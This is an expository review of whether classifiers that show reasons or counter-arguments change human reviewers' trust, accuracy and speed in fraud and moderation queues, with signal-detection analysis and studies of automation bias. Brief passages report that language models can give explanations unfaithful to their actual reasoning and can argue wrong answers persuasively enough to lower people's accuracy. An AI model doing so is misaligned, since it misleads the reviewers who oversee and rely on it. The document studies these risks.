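# Classifiers that give reasons and counter-arguments, compared with classifiers that give only a verdict: effects on investigators' trust, accuracy and speed

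## What the reviewer is shown, and how its effect is measured

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. Banks use classifiers to find probable fraud in payments, and online platforms use them to find posts that break their rules. Security teams use them on network alerts, and police examiners use them on seized files. In much of this work, the program flags a case and a person decides what to do about it. Fraud departments call that person an investigator, and platforms call them a moderator. "Reviewer" here means either.

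The reviewer's screen can show the classifier's verdict alone, the verdict with reasons for it, or the verdict with reasons for and against it. This choice could affect how much reviewers trust the classifier, how many cases they get right and how many they review in an hour. The direction of these effects isn't obvious, because a reason gives reviewers something to check but can also make a wrong verdict more convincing.

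Most of the evidence comes from people who do not review cases for a living. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, 20 of which tested lay people or crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online).

### From flag to decision

In outline, a bank's classifier gives every payment a score between 0 and 1. The bank holds payments that score above a cut-off it has chosen and puts them in a queue. A reviewer looks at each payment's account history and the classifier's output, and blocks the payment, releases it or passes it to a senior colleague. The customer may contest a block. Payments below the cut-off go through without review.

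Platforms have a similar arrangement, which Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) divide into four stages in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*: producing labelled examples, detection, review with appeals, and auditing. Detection has to handle a large volume of content and miss little, so false alarms are acceptable at that stage, and reviewers have to catch them.

Reviewers see only flagged cases, so for them, how often the classifier is right means the share of flags that are correct. That share can be low even when the classifier is good. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard medical example. A mammogram detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, but only 1% of the women screened have cancer, so only about 7% of those who test positive have it. The same arithmetic applies to payments,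 because fraud is also rare.

### One payment, three displays

In an invented case, a retired customer's account sends £1,840 at 02:14 to a payee the customer added eleven minutes earlier, from a phone the bank has not seen before. The classifier flags the payment. The reviewer could see any of the following.

- **Label-only output:** "Likely fraud. Score 0.87."
- **Supporting explanation:** the same verdict and score, then: "The payee is eleven minutes old. The phone is new to this account. The amount is nine times the customer's usual transfer."
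- **Two-sided explanation:** all of the above, then: "Against fraud: the phone connected through the customer's home broadband. The customer told the bank last week about a new handset. The payee's name matches a roofing firm that the customer paid by card in March."

The verdict and the account history behind it are the same each time. A reviewer shown only the verdict could find the roofing firm unaided, if they thought to look and had the time.

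Researchers have no settled name for displays that show the reviewer the arguments. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, contrast "recommendation-driven" systems with "hypothesis-driven" ones, which give no recommendation, only tools for exploring the evidence. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) gives an AI the roles of Recommender, Analyzer and Devil's Advocate. Here, "explanation-first output" means output that puts reasons, including counter-arguments, before or beside the verdict, so that the reviewer weighs them before deciding. If the bank puts the roofing firm behind a "more details" link that reviewers open after they have clicked "block", the output is not explanation-first, even though the explanation is two-sided.

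### A written reason need not be the cause of the verdict

Classifiers that write out reasons are already available. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of language models that anyone can download and run. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a written policy and a piece of content, and returns its reasoning and a conclusion about where the content falls under the policy. A platform can change its rules by editing the policy, without training a new model. HARE, a research system described by Kath and colleagues, generates a rationale for each post before it decides whether the post is hate speech. The rationale names the group under attack and states the implied meaning.

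Both in effect produce a supporting explanation. Kath and colleagues also describe systems that generate arguments on both sides, in which one language model acts as prosecutor, another acts as defender, and a third gives the ruling. The aim is a better automatic verdict, but a platform could also show the two arguments to a human reviewer.

The reasons a classifier gives may not accurately explain why it decided as it did, although OpenAI says developers can review its model's reasoning to understand how it reaches its decisions. A language model writes a piece of a word at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. If the verdict comes first, the reasons that follow cannot have caused it. If the reasons come first, they can influence the verdict, but so can anything else in the case, including details the reasons never mention. Kath and colleagues list "unfaithful explanations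 that diverge from the model's internal reasoning" among the risks of using language models in moderation, but they give no experiment to show how common such explanations are.

Suppose the classifier flagged the £1,840 payment because of the customer's postcode, but its written reasons mention the new phone. The bank could find this out by deleting the phone from the record and running the classifier again. If the score stays at 0.87, the verdict did not depend on the phone.

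How much this matters depends on what the reviewer wants from the reason. To decide this one payment, the reviewer needs to know whether the phone really is new and whether a new phone points to fraud, and neither answer depends on how the classifier reached its verdict. To learn when the classifier tends to go wrong, the reviewer needs to know what caused its verdicts. If it is flagging payments because of their postcode, hundreds of sensible reasons about phones and payees won't reveal that. The quality of the reason also doesn't settle whether the verdict is right, since, as Raees and Papangelis point out, a correct prediction can come with an incorrect explanation and vice versa.

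### Trust, reliance and two ways of getting it wrong

Trust is the reviewer's belief that the classifier will help when the answer is uncertain, while reliance is following the classifier's verdict. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording what people decide. A reviewer can have one without the other. For example, a reviewer with forty cases left at the end of a shift may follow the classifier despite thinking little of it.

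Over-reliance means accepting a wrong verdict, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. If the classifier flags the retired customer's payment to a roofer as fraud, blocking the payment is over-reliance when the roofer is genuine, and releasing it is under-reliance when the "roofer" is a thief.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated verdict instead of checking the evidence oneself. It includes relying on the absence of a flag, which a reviewer may take as proof that nothing is wrong. Automation bias describes how the reviewer reached a decision, while over-reliance, with which it is often confused, describes how the decision turned out. A reviewer who clicks "block" on every flag without reading it shows automation bias even when every flag is right. Over-reliance can also occur without automation bias, as when a reviewer checks everything and still falls for a misleading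 account history.

The agreement rate is the share of all verdicts, right or wrong, that the reviewer accepts. It is the easiest of these figures to collect because it requires only a log of clicks. Measuring over-reliance requires knowing which verdicts were wrong, and a bank may not learn that until weeks later, when a customer complains or a fraud claim comes in.

Researchers calculate "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" with different denominators, so their results are easy to misread. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only the problems on which the user's first answer differed from the AI's. Among those problems, over-reliance is the share of wrong AI answers that the user switched to, and under-reliance is the share of right AI answers that the user did not switch to. The argument for this method, also made by von Felten and colleagues, is that nobody can tell whether a person relied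 on the AI if the person already agreed with it. But the method needs a first answer given before the verdict appears, which is a practical problem in an ordinary queue, where the verdict is on the screen from the start.

Acceptance rates differ greatly depending on whether they are counted over first disagreements or over all verdicts. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, some of them dermatologists and colonoscopy specialists and many of them crowdworkers. The AI was right 77% of the time. People first disagreed with it in about a third of all cases. In those cases, they switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, which looks like stubbornness. If nobody abandons an answer that the AI shares, as the paper's model assumes, the same people ended up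 agreeing with roughly 82% of all right verdicts and 55% of all wrong ones, which makes them look rather compliant. From here on, acceptance means the share of all verdicts accepted, which can be measured from a queue's own records.

### Telling right verdicts from wrong ones

Two measures describe how a reviewer responds to the classifier's verdicts. H (for "hit") is the share of right verdicts that the reviewer accepts, and F (for "false alarm") is the share of wrong verdicts that the reviewer accepts. Over-reliance is F, and under-reliance is 1 − H. An ideal reviewer would have an H of 100% and an F of 0%.

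Real displays tend to move both shares in the same direction, so it helps to have one number for how well a reviewer tells right verdicts from wrong ones, whatever the reviewer's general readiness to accept. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with people trying to pick out faint signals from noise, supplies it:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here z(H) is the point on the standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has a share H of the curve's area to its left. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(35%) is −0.39.

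The formula is based on a model in which each verdict gives the reviewer a weaker or stronger impression that it is right. The strength of these impressions follows one bell curve for right verdicts and another, overlapping curve with a lower mean for wrong verdicts. The reviewer accepts a verdict when the impression is stronger than some threshold. d′ is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out for the simplest version, in which both curves are equally wide. At d′ = 0, the reviewer is as likely to accept a wrong verdict as a right one.

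Moving the threshold changes H and F but not d′. The threshold's position is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is negative for a reviewer inclined to accept. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes much the same distinction in terms of payoffs, between what people lose by following advice too often or too seldom and what they lose by failing to tell the cases apart.

The formula gives no finite value for a reviewer who accepts every right verdict, because z(100%) is infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of verdicts before dividing. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction in a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones.

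As that study shows, researchers use d′ for other tasks too, and what counts as a hit can differ. Benk and Miller showed people sets of sixteen words and asked whether a particular theme was present. They counted a hit when someone found a theme that was there, whatever the AI had said. A hit can also mean accepting a correct AI verdict. In a queue where every verdict is "fraud", the two definitions agree, because accepting a correct verdict is the same as spotting a real fraud. When the AI sometimes says yes and sometimes no, the definitions differ, and the two values of d′ aren't directly comparable.

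### A thousand flagged payments

The acceptance rates in the following table are invented to illustrate how the measures behave. They assume that supporting reasons make a reviewer more willing to accept any verdict, while reasons on both sides make the reviewer more selective.

| Display | H | F | d′ | Correct out of 1,000, classifier right in 800 | Agreement rate, classifier right in 800 | Correct out of 1,000, classifier right in 500 |
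|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | 820 | 82% | 700 |
| Supporting | 95% | 70% | 1.12 | 820 | 90% | 625 |
| Two-sided | 85% | 35% | 1.42 | 810 | 75% | 750 |

A decision is correct when the reviewer accepts a right verdict or rejects a wrong one. If the classifier is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who sees only the label accepts 720 right verdicts (90% of 800) and rejects 100 wrong ones (half of 200), making 820 correct decisions.

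Now suppose the bank adds supporting reasons, and agreement rises from 82% to 90%. Reviewers accept 40 more right verdicts than before and 40 more wrong ones, so the number of correct decisions stays the same. A manager with only the click log might well report that reviewers and classifier are working together better.

An agreement rate on its own is very weak evidence of accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, their accuracy can range from 33.3%, if they reject only correct verdicts, to 100%, if they reject only incorrect ones. By the same reasoning, the table's 90% agreement is compatible with anything from 700 to 900 correct decisions.

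Both totals are 820, but the errors fall on different people. With the bare label, 80 frauds get through and 100 honest customers have a payment blocked. With supporting reasons, the figures are 40 and 140. Benk and Miller found a similar shift in an experiment with 290 online participants and an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between displays, so measuring accuracy alone would have shown no effect. But compared with people who had no AI, those who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they said that the theme was there (c was 0.19 lower), and those who also saw an explanation needed less still (0.34 lower).

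When the classifier is right in only 500 of the 1,000 cases, the order changes. The two-sided display gives 750 correct decisions, the bare label 700 and the supporting explanation 625. The reviewers behave exactly as before, but there are more wrong verdicts for them to accept.

Compared with the bare label, supporting reasons lead reviewers to accept 5 more of every hundred right verdicts and 20 more of every hundred wrong ones. They therefore improve accuracy only if right verdicts outnumber wrong ones by more than four to one, which means the classifier is right more than 80% of the time. Two-sided reasons lead reviewers to accept 5 fewer of every hundred right verdicts and 15 fewer of every hundred wrong ones, so they improve on the bare label only if the ratio is below three to one, or 75%. In this example, the two-sided display is best below 75%, the bare label between 75% and 80%,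 and the supporting explanation above 80%. A display can therefore have the highest d′ of the three and still be the wrong one to install. Berger and colleagues reach a related result with their own model, in which leaning towards acceptance improves the result when the AI is more accurate than the person and can do harm when the person is more accurate.

These points depend on how much each kind of error costs. If a missed fraud costs the bank four times as much as a wrongly blocked payment, showing supporting reasons becomes better than showing only the label once the classifier is right half the time.

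Real data can resemble the supporting row. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. Between the two ends of the range, decisions in which people followed correct advice rose from 50.8% to 58.0% of all trials, and decisions in which they followed wrong advice rose from 14.1% to 16.1%. Dividing by 75 and 25 respectively gives an increase in H from about 68% to 77% and in F from about 56% to 64%. This is almost exactly the difference we would expect if people had simply agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Correct decisions rose from about 62% to 67%, compared with the 75% that people would have achieved by following the AI every time. They rose because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so F would have had to rise three times as fast as H to cancel the gain.

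That last comparison also applies to the invented example. With a classifier that is right in 800 cases, a bank that blocked every flagged payment without review would make 800 correct decisions, so the reviewers add at most 20. Once the classifier is right more than about 86% of the time, blocking everything gives more correct decisions than review with any of the three displays. A bank might still want the reviewers to help customers whose payments are wrongly on hold, but not to raise the total number of correct decisions.

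The example leaves out some things that matter in a real queue, such as the extra time it takes to read reasons. It also keeps H and F fixed as the classifier gets better or worse, although reviewers who notice a run of bad flags will presumably accept fewer of them. Finally, it assumes that every display uses the same classifier, which may not be possible on a real platform. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. If the label-only classifier were right in 850 cases and the reason-writing one in 800, and reviewers' acceptance rates stayed as in the table, there would be 840 correct decisions with the bare label and 820 with the supporting explanation.

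## Theories of when reasons help a reviewer check and when they persuade

The thousand-payment example was based on the assumptions that supporting reasons make a reviewer more willing to accept any verdict, and that reasons on both sides make the reviewer more selective. Whether either assumption holds depends on whether reviewers use a reason to check the verdict or simply take it as a sign that the classifier is competent. Researchers have developed rival theories based on these possibilities.

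### When checking is worth the effort

People often accept wrong AI advice even when it comes with an explanation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that this over-reliance is a choice, not the result of built-in biases in human thinking, as is commonly thought. A person can accept the advice, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the advice. People weigh the effort each option takes against its benefits, such as pay, and pick the one that seems most worthwhile, often without noticing that they are choosing. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort.

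A simplified version of the argument fits on one line. Let p be the reviewer's own estimate of the chance that the verdict is wrong, and let v be what it is worth to the reviewer to catch a wrong one. Checking takes effort c without the explanation and e with it. If a check always reveals the truth, the reviewer checks whenever pv is greater than the effort, so the explanation changes what the reviewer does only when

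$$e < pv < c$$

Suppose a reviewer thinks one flag in five is wrong and would work ten minutes to avoid a mistake. The reviewer will then spend up to two minutes, a fifth of that time, checking a flag. If a case takes ninety seconds to check without reasons, the reviewer will check it anyway. If it takes twenty minutes without reasons and five with them, the reviewer will accept the verdict unchecked either way. If the reasons cut the twenty minutes to one, the reviewer will check.

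Vasconcelos and colleagues think that earlier experiments mostly found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In a reading test, for example, the AI's argument can be as much work to read as the passage. The researchers used mazes to vary the effort. In their first study, 340 online participants had to pick the true exit from four, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Half of them also saw the suggested route highlighted, and when the advice was wrong, the route ran through a wall. Highlighting reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares) and made no difference in the smallest (10 by 10), as the account predicts. But the researchers didn't find the reduction they had also predicted in the 25-by-25 mazes. The account seems right about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't specify how hard a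 case has to be for an explanation to help.

Mazes also suit explanations unusually well, because a route through a wall is visibly wrong. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone decide only as far as it lets them verify the AI's answer. Most explanations list the features that most influenced the AI, which is rarely enough to verify its answer. A wrong verdict can come with a credible reason, and a reviewer may reject a correct verdict because the reason given for it is bad. Even a reviewer who avoids that mistake has to decide the case from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

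Fok and Weld set a demanding standard of success, "complementary performance", in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. In one of their examples, perfect verification makes even an inaccurate AI useful. Avery classifies 80% of images correctly, and the AI only 10%. If Avery can always tell when the AI is right, Avery can accept its answer in those cases and classify the rest alone, for an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

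As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from published experiments. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not outperform both. In the remaining three it did, but so did pairs in which the person saw only the AI's answer and confidence score. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld labelled the explanations after the results were published. Without a prior measure of verifiability, it is hard to rule out that the results influenced the labels.

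*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) provides some further support. Participants in this experiment could open the documents behind an AI's answer, and they overwhelmingly named those documents as their most useful source of information, whether or not they also had an explanation. These are participants' own judgments of usefulness, and the documents may not have improved their decisions.

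The two accounts overlap considerably, but they differ on the effect of higher stakes. A larger reward for accuracy should make reviewers check a case that is merely laborious, and Vasconcelos and colleagues did find less over-reliance when they paid more for correct answers. But the reward won't help if nothing on the screen could settle the case.

### When a reason works as a sign of competence

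Both accounts assume that people at least consider using the explanation's content. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) doubt that people usually do this. Evaluating every explanation is tiring, so people form a general impression of how good the AI is and rely on it in each case. Seeing an explanation improves that impression, whatever the explanation says.

Several features of a text could have this effect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues mention fluency and superficial marks of expertise in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Length is another. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even where the answers were no more accurate.

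Trusting a fluent explanation is a reasonable shortcut if people who explain an answer well are usually right about it. The shortcut is riskier with a language model. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model can make an explanation more persuasive without being any more confident in the answer. Participants in that study followed both right and wrong predictions more often when a written explanation came with them.

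In signal-detection terms, a reason that only makes the classifier seem competent lowers the reviewer's threshold for accepting a verdict. It doesn't change d′, the reviewer's ability to tell correct verdicts from wrong ones, so the rates of accepting correct verdicts (H) and wrong verdicts (F) both rise. The cost-and-benefit account implies that a reason has no effect if it doesn't make checking easier, whereas the persuasion account implies that such a reason makes reviewers accept more wrong verdicts.

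Still, people pay some attention to what an explanation says. Kim and colleagues found that participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, so at least some of them must have read it closely enough to notice.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that the problem starts with the recommendation, because people who see one answer tend to fixate on it, and the usual explanation then gives reasons for that answer and against the others. Miller says experts instead use intuition to find a few likely hypotheses, then look for evidence for and against each. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then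 looked for evidence against it.

Miller's "evaluative AI" therefore need not recommend anything. It filters out unlikely options and shows the evidence for and against whichever hypothesis the person chooses to test. In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven diagnoses to three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, sees that the lesion's colour and bleeding support that diagnosis and that its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it.

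Miller accepts that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, but he hopes they will engage more when they control which hypotheses to explore. Early tests have had mixed results. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports higher accuracy, while *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports no significant improvement.

Miller doesn't expect his design to reduce mental effort. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, and acknowledges that recommendations may work best for decisions "at scale". Decisions in a fraud queue can have those stakes, but they are frequent. Every payment in the queue is there because the classifier flagged it, so hiding the verdict conceals very little unless the bank mixes in some payments that the classifier passed.

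### Whether to show the opposing case

A two-sided explanation is a milder change because it keeps the verdict. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) defends two-sided explanations with a courtroom analogy. An explanation is an argument for the verdict, and the person deciding is the judge, who may give the argument too much weight if nobody answers it. A specific objection, such as "The phone connected through the customer's home broadband", also gives the reviewer one line of the record to check.

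Fok and Weld conjecture that showing alternatives may make an answer verifiable. They imagine an AI that is asked which of a maze's three exits has the shortest route. Showing only the route to its chosen exit does little to prove that the answer is right. If the AI showed the shortest route to each exit, a person could compare them.

There is also a statistical argument. When the verdict is wrong, the opposing case should be the stronger one, because the facts are on its side. Suppose that arguments vary in how convincing they are, with a standard deviation of 1, and that an argument for the truth is on average more convincing by an amount δ. Leave aside the reviewer's own knowledge of the case. A reviewer who sees only the supporting argument then has a d′ of δ. A reviewer who weighs the two arguments against each other gets the benefit of δ twice, while the random variation grows only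 by a factor of √2 if the arguments vary independently:

$$d' = \frac{2\delta}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 1.41\,\delta$$

Fluency that makes both arguments equally impressive cancels out, which is an attractive feature if persuasion is the worry.

All of this depends on δ being greater than zero, and a language model may be able to argue a false case about as well as a true one. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet chat with people who were taking a quiz with two possible answers to each question. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. People chose the model's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. People who already know the answer will choose it however well the model argues, so this gap doesn't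 show that true arguments were more convincing. The experiment does show that arguing for wrong answers made people less accurate. These were chats about quiz questions, though, and the model's influence waned over repeated exchanges, so reviewers who see hundreds of its arguments may be harder to persuade.

Even if δ is positive, reviewers can give objections too much weight. Suppose δ is 1 and a reviewer who sees only supporting reasons accepts 90% of right verdicts and 61% of wrong ones. If the same reviewer sees both arguments and sides with the more convincing one, those figures fall to 76% and 24%. When the classifier is right more than about 73% of the time, this lowers the total number of correct decisions, because the additional right verdicts rejected outnumber the additional wrong ones caught. A reviewer who remembered how often the classifier is right would require a stronger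 objection before rejecting a verdict, and could still accept 90% of right verdicts but only 45% of wrong ones. Whether reviewers do this is an empirical question. Le and colleagues report slightly more under-reliance when people see evidence on both sides than when they see a recommendation.

Reingold and colleagues have a partial remedy for objections that a model produces on demand. They show an opposing argument only when a second classifier reaches the opposite verdict, so the presence of an objection is itself informative. Two classifiers can't disagree on more cases than their error rates added together. The two they trained to spot fake hotel reviews were 87% and 79% accurate, so they could have disagreed on at most 34% of reviews, and they disagreed on 10%. A reviewer would therefore have much less to read than if every case came with an objection. But the reviewer gets no warning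 when both classifiers make the same mistake.

### A post and a payment

If a platform bans a particular slur outright, and the classifier flags a 3,000-word post and highlights the word, the reviewer can confirm the verdict in a second. Supporting reasons should be most useful in cases like this, and an opposing argument adds nothing. Most of the benefit disappears if the post is a single line, because the reviewer can read the whole post as quickly as the highlight.

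If the rule instead bans hate speech in general, the highlighted word may belong to a message that the writer received and is complaining about. The highlight shows what the classifier reacted to, but not whether the post breaks the rule. Fok and Weld accordingly class an experiment that highlighted words in toxic comments as one in which the explanation did not allow verification. An objection such as "the writer is quoting someone else" could help with such a post, because the reviewer can check it by reading the sentence before.

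The payment to the roofer is harder to check. Suppose a thief posing as the roofer has talked the retired customer into paying from the new phone, over the home broadband. A payment to the genuine roofer could leave the same record. The reviewer then can't tell the two payments apart, even if every reason on the screen is true and easy to confirm. For such pairs the hit rate H equals the false-alarm rate F, so d′ is 0 with any of the three displays. Fok and Weld also list a fraud-detection experiment among those without verification.

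They also object to judging reliance by outcomes in cases like this. If two loan applicants look identical but one repays and the other defaults, accepting the AI's advice to approve both counts as right for the first and as over-reliance for the second. They would ask whether the reviewer had good grounds to expect the AI to do better than the reviewer on such cases.

If the persuasion account is right, fluent supporting reasons are especially risky for this payment, because nothing in the record would clearly show the reviewer that they were wrong. The opposing case can't settle the matter either, but it might prompt the reviewer to phone the customer, which could settle it. The better decision would then take more of the reviewer's time.

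### What each account predicts

The theories deal more with accuracy and over-reliance than with time, so most entries in the table's last column are inferences from their premises. The first three rows compare giving supporting reasons with giving only a verdict.

| Account | Accuracy | Over-reliance | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and benefit | Rises where cases are laborious and the reasons make checking quick; elsewhere little change | Falls in the same cases, and falls as stakes rise | Longer for reviewers who used to accept without checking, shorter for those who used to work unaided |
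| Verifiability | Beats both reviewer and classifier only where the reasons settle the answer | Falls only where the reasons settle the answer | Shorter when the reasons prove the verdict; no saving when they turn out to be wrong |
| Persuasion | Rises if the classifier is right often enough, otherwise falls; d′ stays the same | Rises, especially with long or fluent reasons | Unclear: more to read, but less looking at the case |
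| Evaluative AI, with no verdict | Rises | Falls, because there is no verdict to follow | Probably longer, with more mental effort |
| Two-sided reasons, if the true side argues better | d′ rises; accuracy rises unless reviewers give objections too much weight | Falls | Longer |
| Two-sided reasons, if both sides argue equally well | d′ does not rise; accuracy falls if the classifier is usually right | Falls, along with acceptance of right verdicts | Longer |

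The clearest test between the persuasion and cost-benefit theories is in cases where reasons don't make checking easier. If reviewers accept more wrong verdicts in those cases when they see reasons, persuasion is the better explanation. Two-sided reasons could reduce over-reliance simply by making reviewers more doubtful, so the better measure of their effect is d′, which separates the ability to discriminate from a general tendency to doubt.

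## Automation bias among experts who are given a bare verdict

Giving reasons can reduce over-reliance only if reviewers over-rely on a bare verdict. Trained reviewers might not, since they can judge a case for themselves. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from cockpits and radiology departments, where researchers can plant wrong verdicts and record who follows them.

### Students with a cockpit aid

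*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, was the first study to directly compare the same cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The participants were 80 students, not pilots. Each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. The student had to press the right button when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map.

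Half of the students also had a monitoring aid, which announced each event and the button to press. The researchers told them that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. On six it gave no prompt, so a student who relied on it would miss the event, an error of omission. On the other six it recommended an action that the gauges or the map on the same screen contradicted, and obeying it was an error of commission. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this and four related experiments, students with the aid missed on average 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also obeyed on average 3.92 of the six wrong prompts (65%), and nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six.

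On average, these students guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when its true accuracy was 94% for each kind of failure. Low trust therefore did not prevent high reliance, at least in people who also had to operate a joystick.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those who did not. On the 88 events where the aid was right, the aided students got 83.0 right and the unaided students 71.9. On the 12 where it failed, the aided students got 5.6 right and the unaided students 11.8. The aid thus increased correct responses by about 13 per hundred events when it was right and reduced them by about 52 per hundred when it was wrong. If the students had behaved the same way with a less accurate aid, they would have done better without one once its accuracy fell below about 80%.

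A fraud reviewer faces mainly errors of commission, because the payments that the classifier misses never reach the queue. But a reviewer can also make errors of omission within a case. Suppose five payments left the retired customer's account that night and the classifier flagged only the £1,840 payment. The reviewer may release the other four without looking at them, even though one went to the same thief.

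### Pilots, and the limits of training

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested airline pilots because students might lack professional habits. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. In one event described by Aviation Today, the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots before the flight that five other indicators would also show a real fire, but nearly all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that a warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

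These pilots knew the correct rule and did not apply it, which is a problem for any remedy that relies on telling people the rule. However, the event has no comparison group of pilots without the warning system. In an experiment by other researchers, which Aviation Today also mentions, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with paper checklists.

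Skitka tested several remedies on another 144 students, using the same simulator. Some worked alone and others in pairs, with the second student helping to watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems. Some students saw the word "Verify" next to every prompt. In training, one group learned that they could check the aid against the gauges, a second learned that they must, and a third learned about errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them.

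Neither the partner, the "Verify" label nor an instruction to check made a significant difference. Students whose training described the errors obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong prompts, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training. That is a third fewer, but still more than two in five, and training students about the errors did not reduce errors of omission.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experimental literature in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. They also examined complacency, a failure to monitor a machine closely enough, which occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It too affects experts and does not disappear with simple practice. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two problems overlap because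 attention is central to both. An operator who has stopped checking the gauges will miss problems the aid fails to flag, as well as evidence that a prompt is wrong.

If attention is the cause of automation bias, that helps explain why experience doesn't cure it. When an aid is mostly reliable, most checks find nothing. Each check takes attention from other tasks, and skipping it usually does no harm. On the cost-and-benefit account, experience may make checking quicker, but it also lowers the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the verdict is wrong. Reviewers in a fraud queue may learn even less from experience, since a reviewer who wrongly blocks a payment may never hear what happened to the customer.

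Skitka has also suggested social explanations. People work less hard in a group than alone, and they may treat the computer as another member of the group. They may also defer to it as an authority. In her data, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" obeyed more wrong prompts (a correlation of 0.66), which fits the idea of shared responsibility. But they answered that question after the trials, so some may have been describing their behavior rather than its cause.

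### Radiologists given right and wrong categories

Radiology is more like reviewing a queue than flying is, because radiologists look at one case at a time and don't also have to control an aircraft. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested, but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

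The first two columns of figures in the table come from Dratsch and colleagues, and the other two follow from them by arithmetic.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct over the 40 mammograms | Lowest possible d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 0.2 |
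| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 0.8 |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the inexperienced ones, but still rated more than half incorrectly.

A radiologist who copied the suggestion every time would have been right on 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. On average, the very experienced group beat that by only about a percentage point, and the other two groups did worse.

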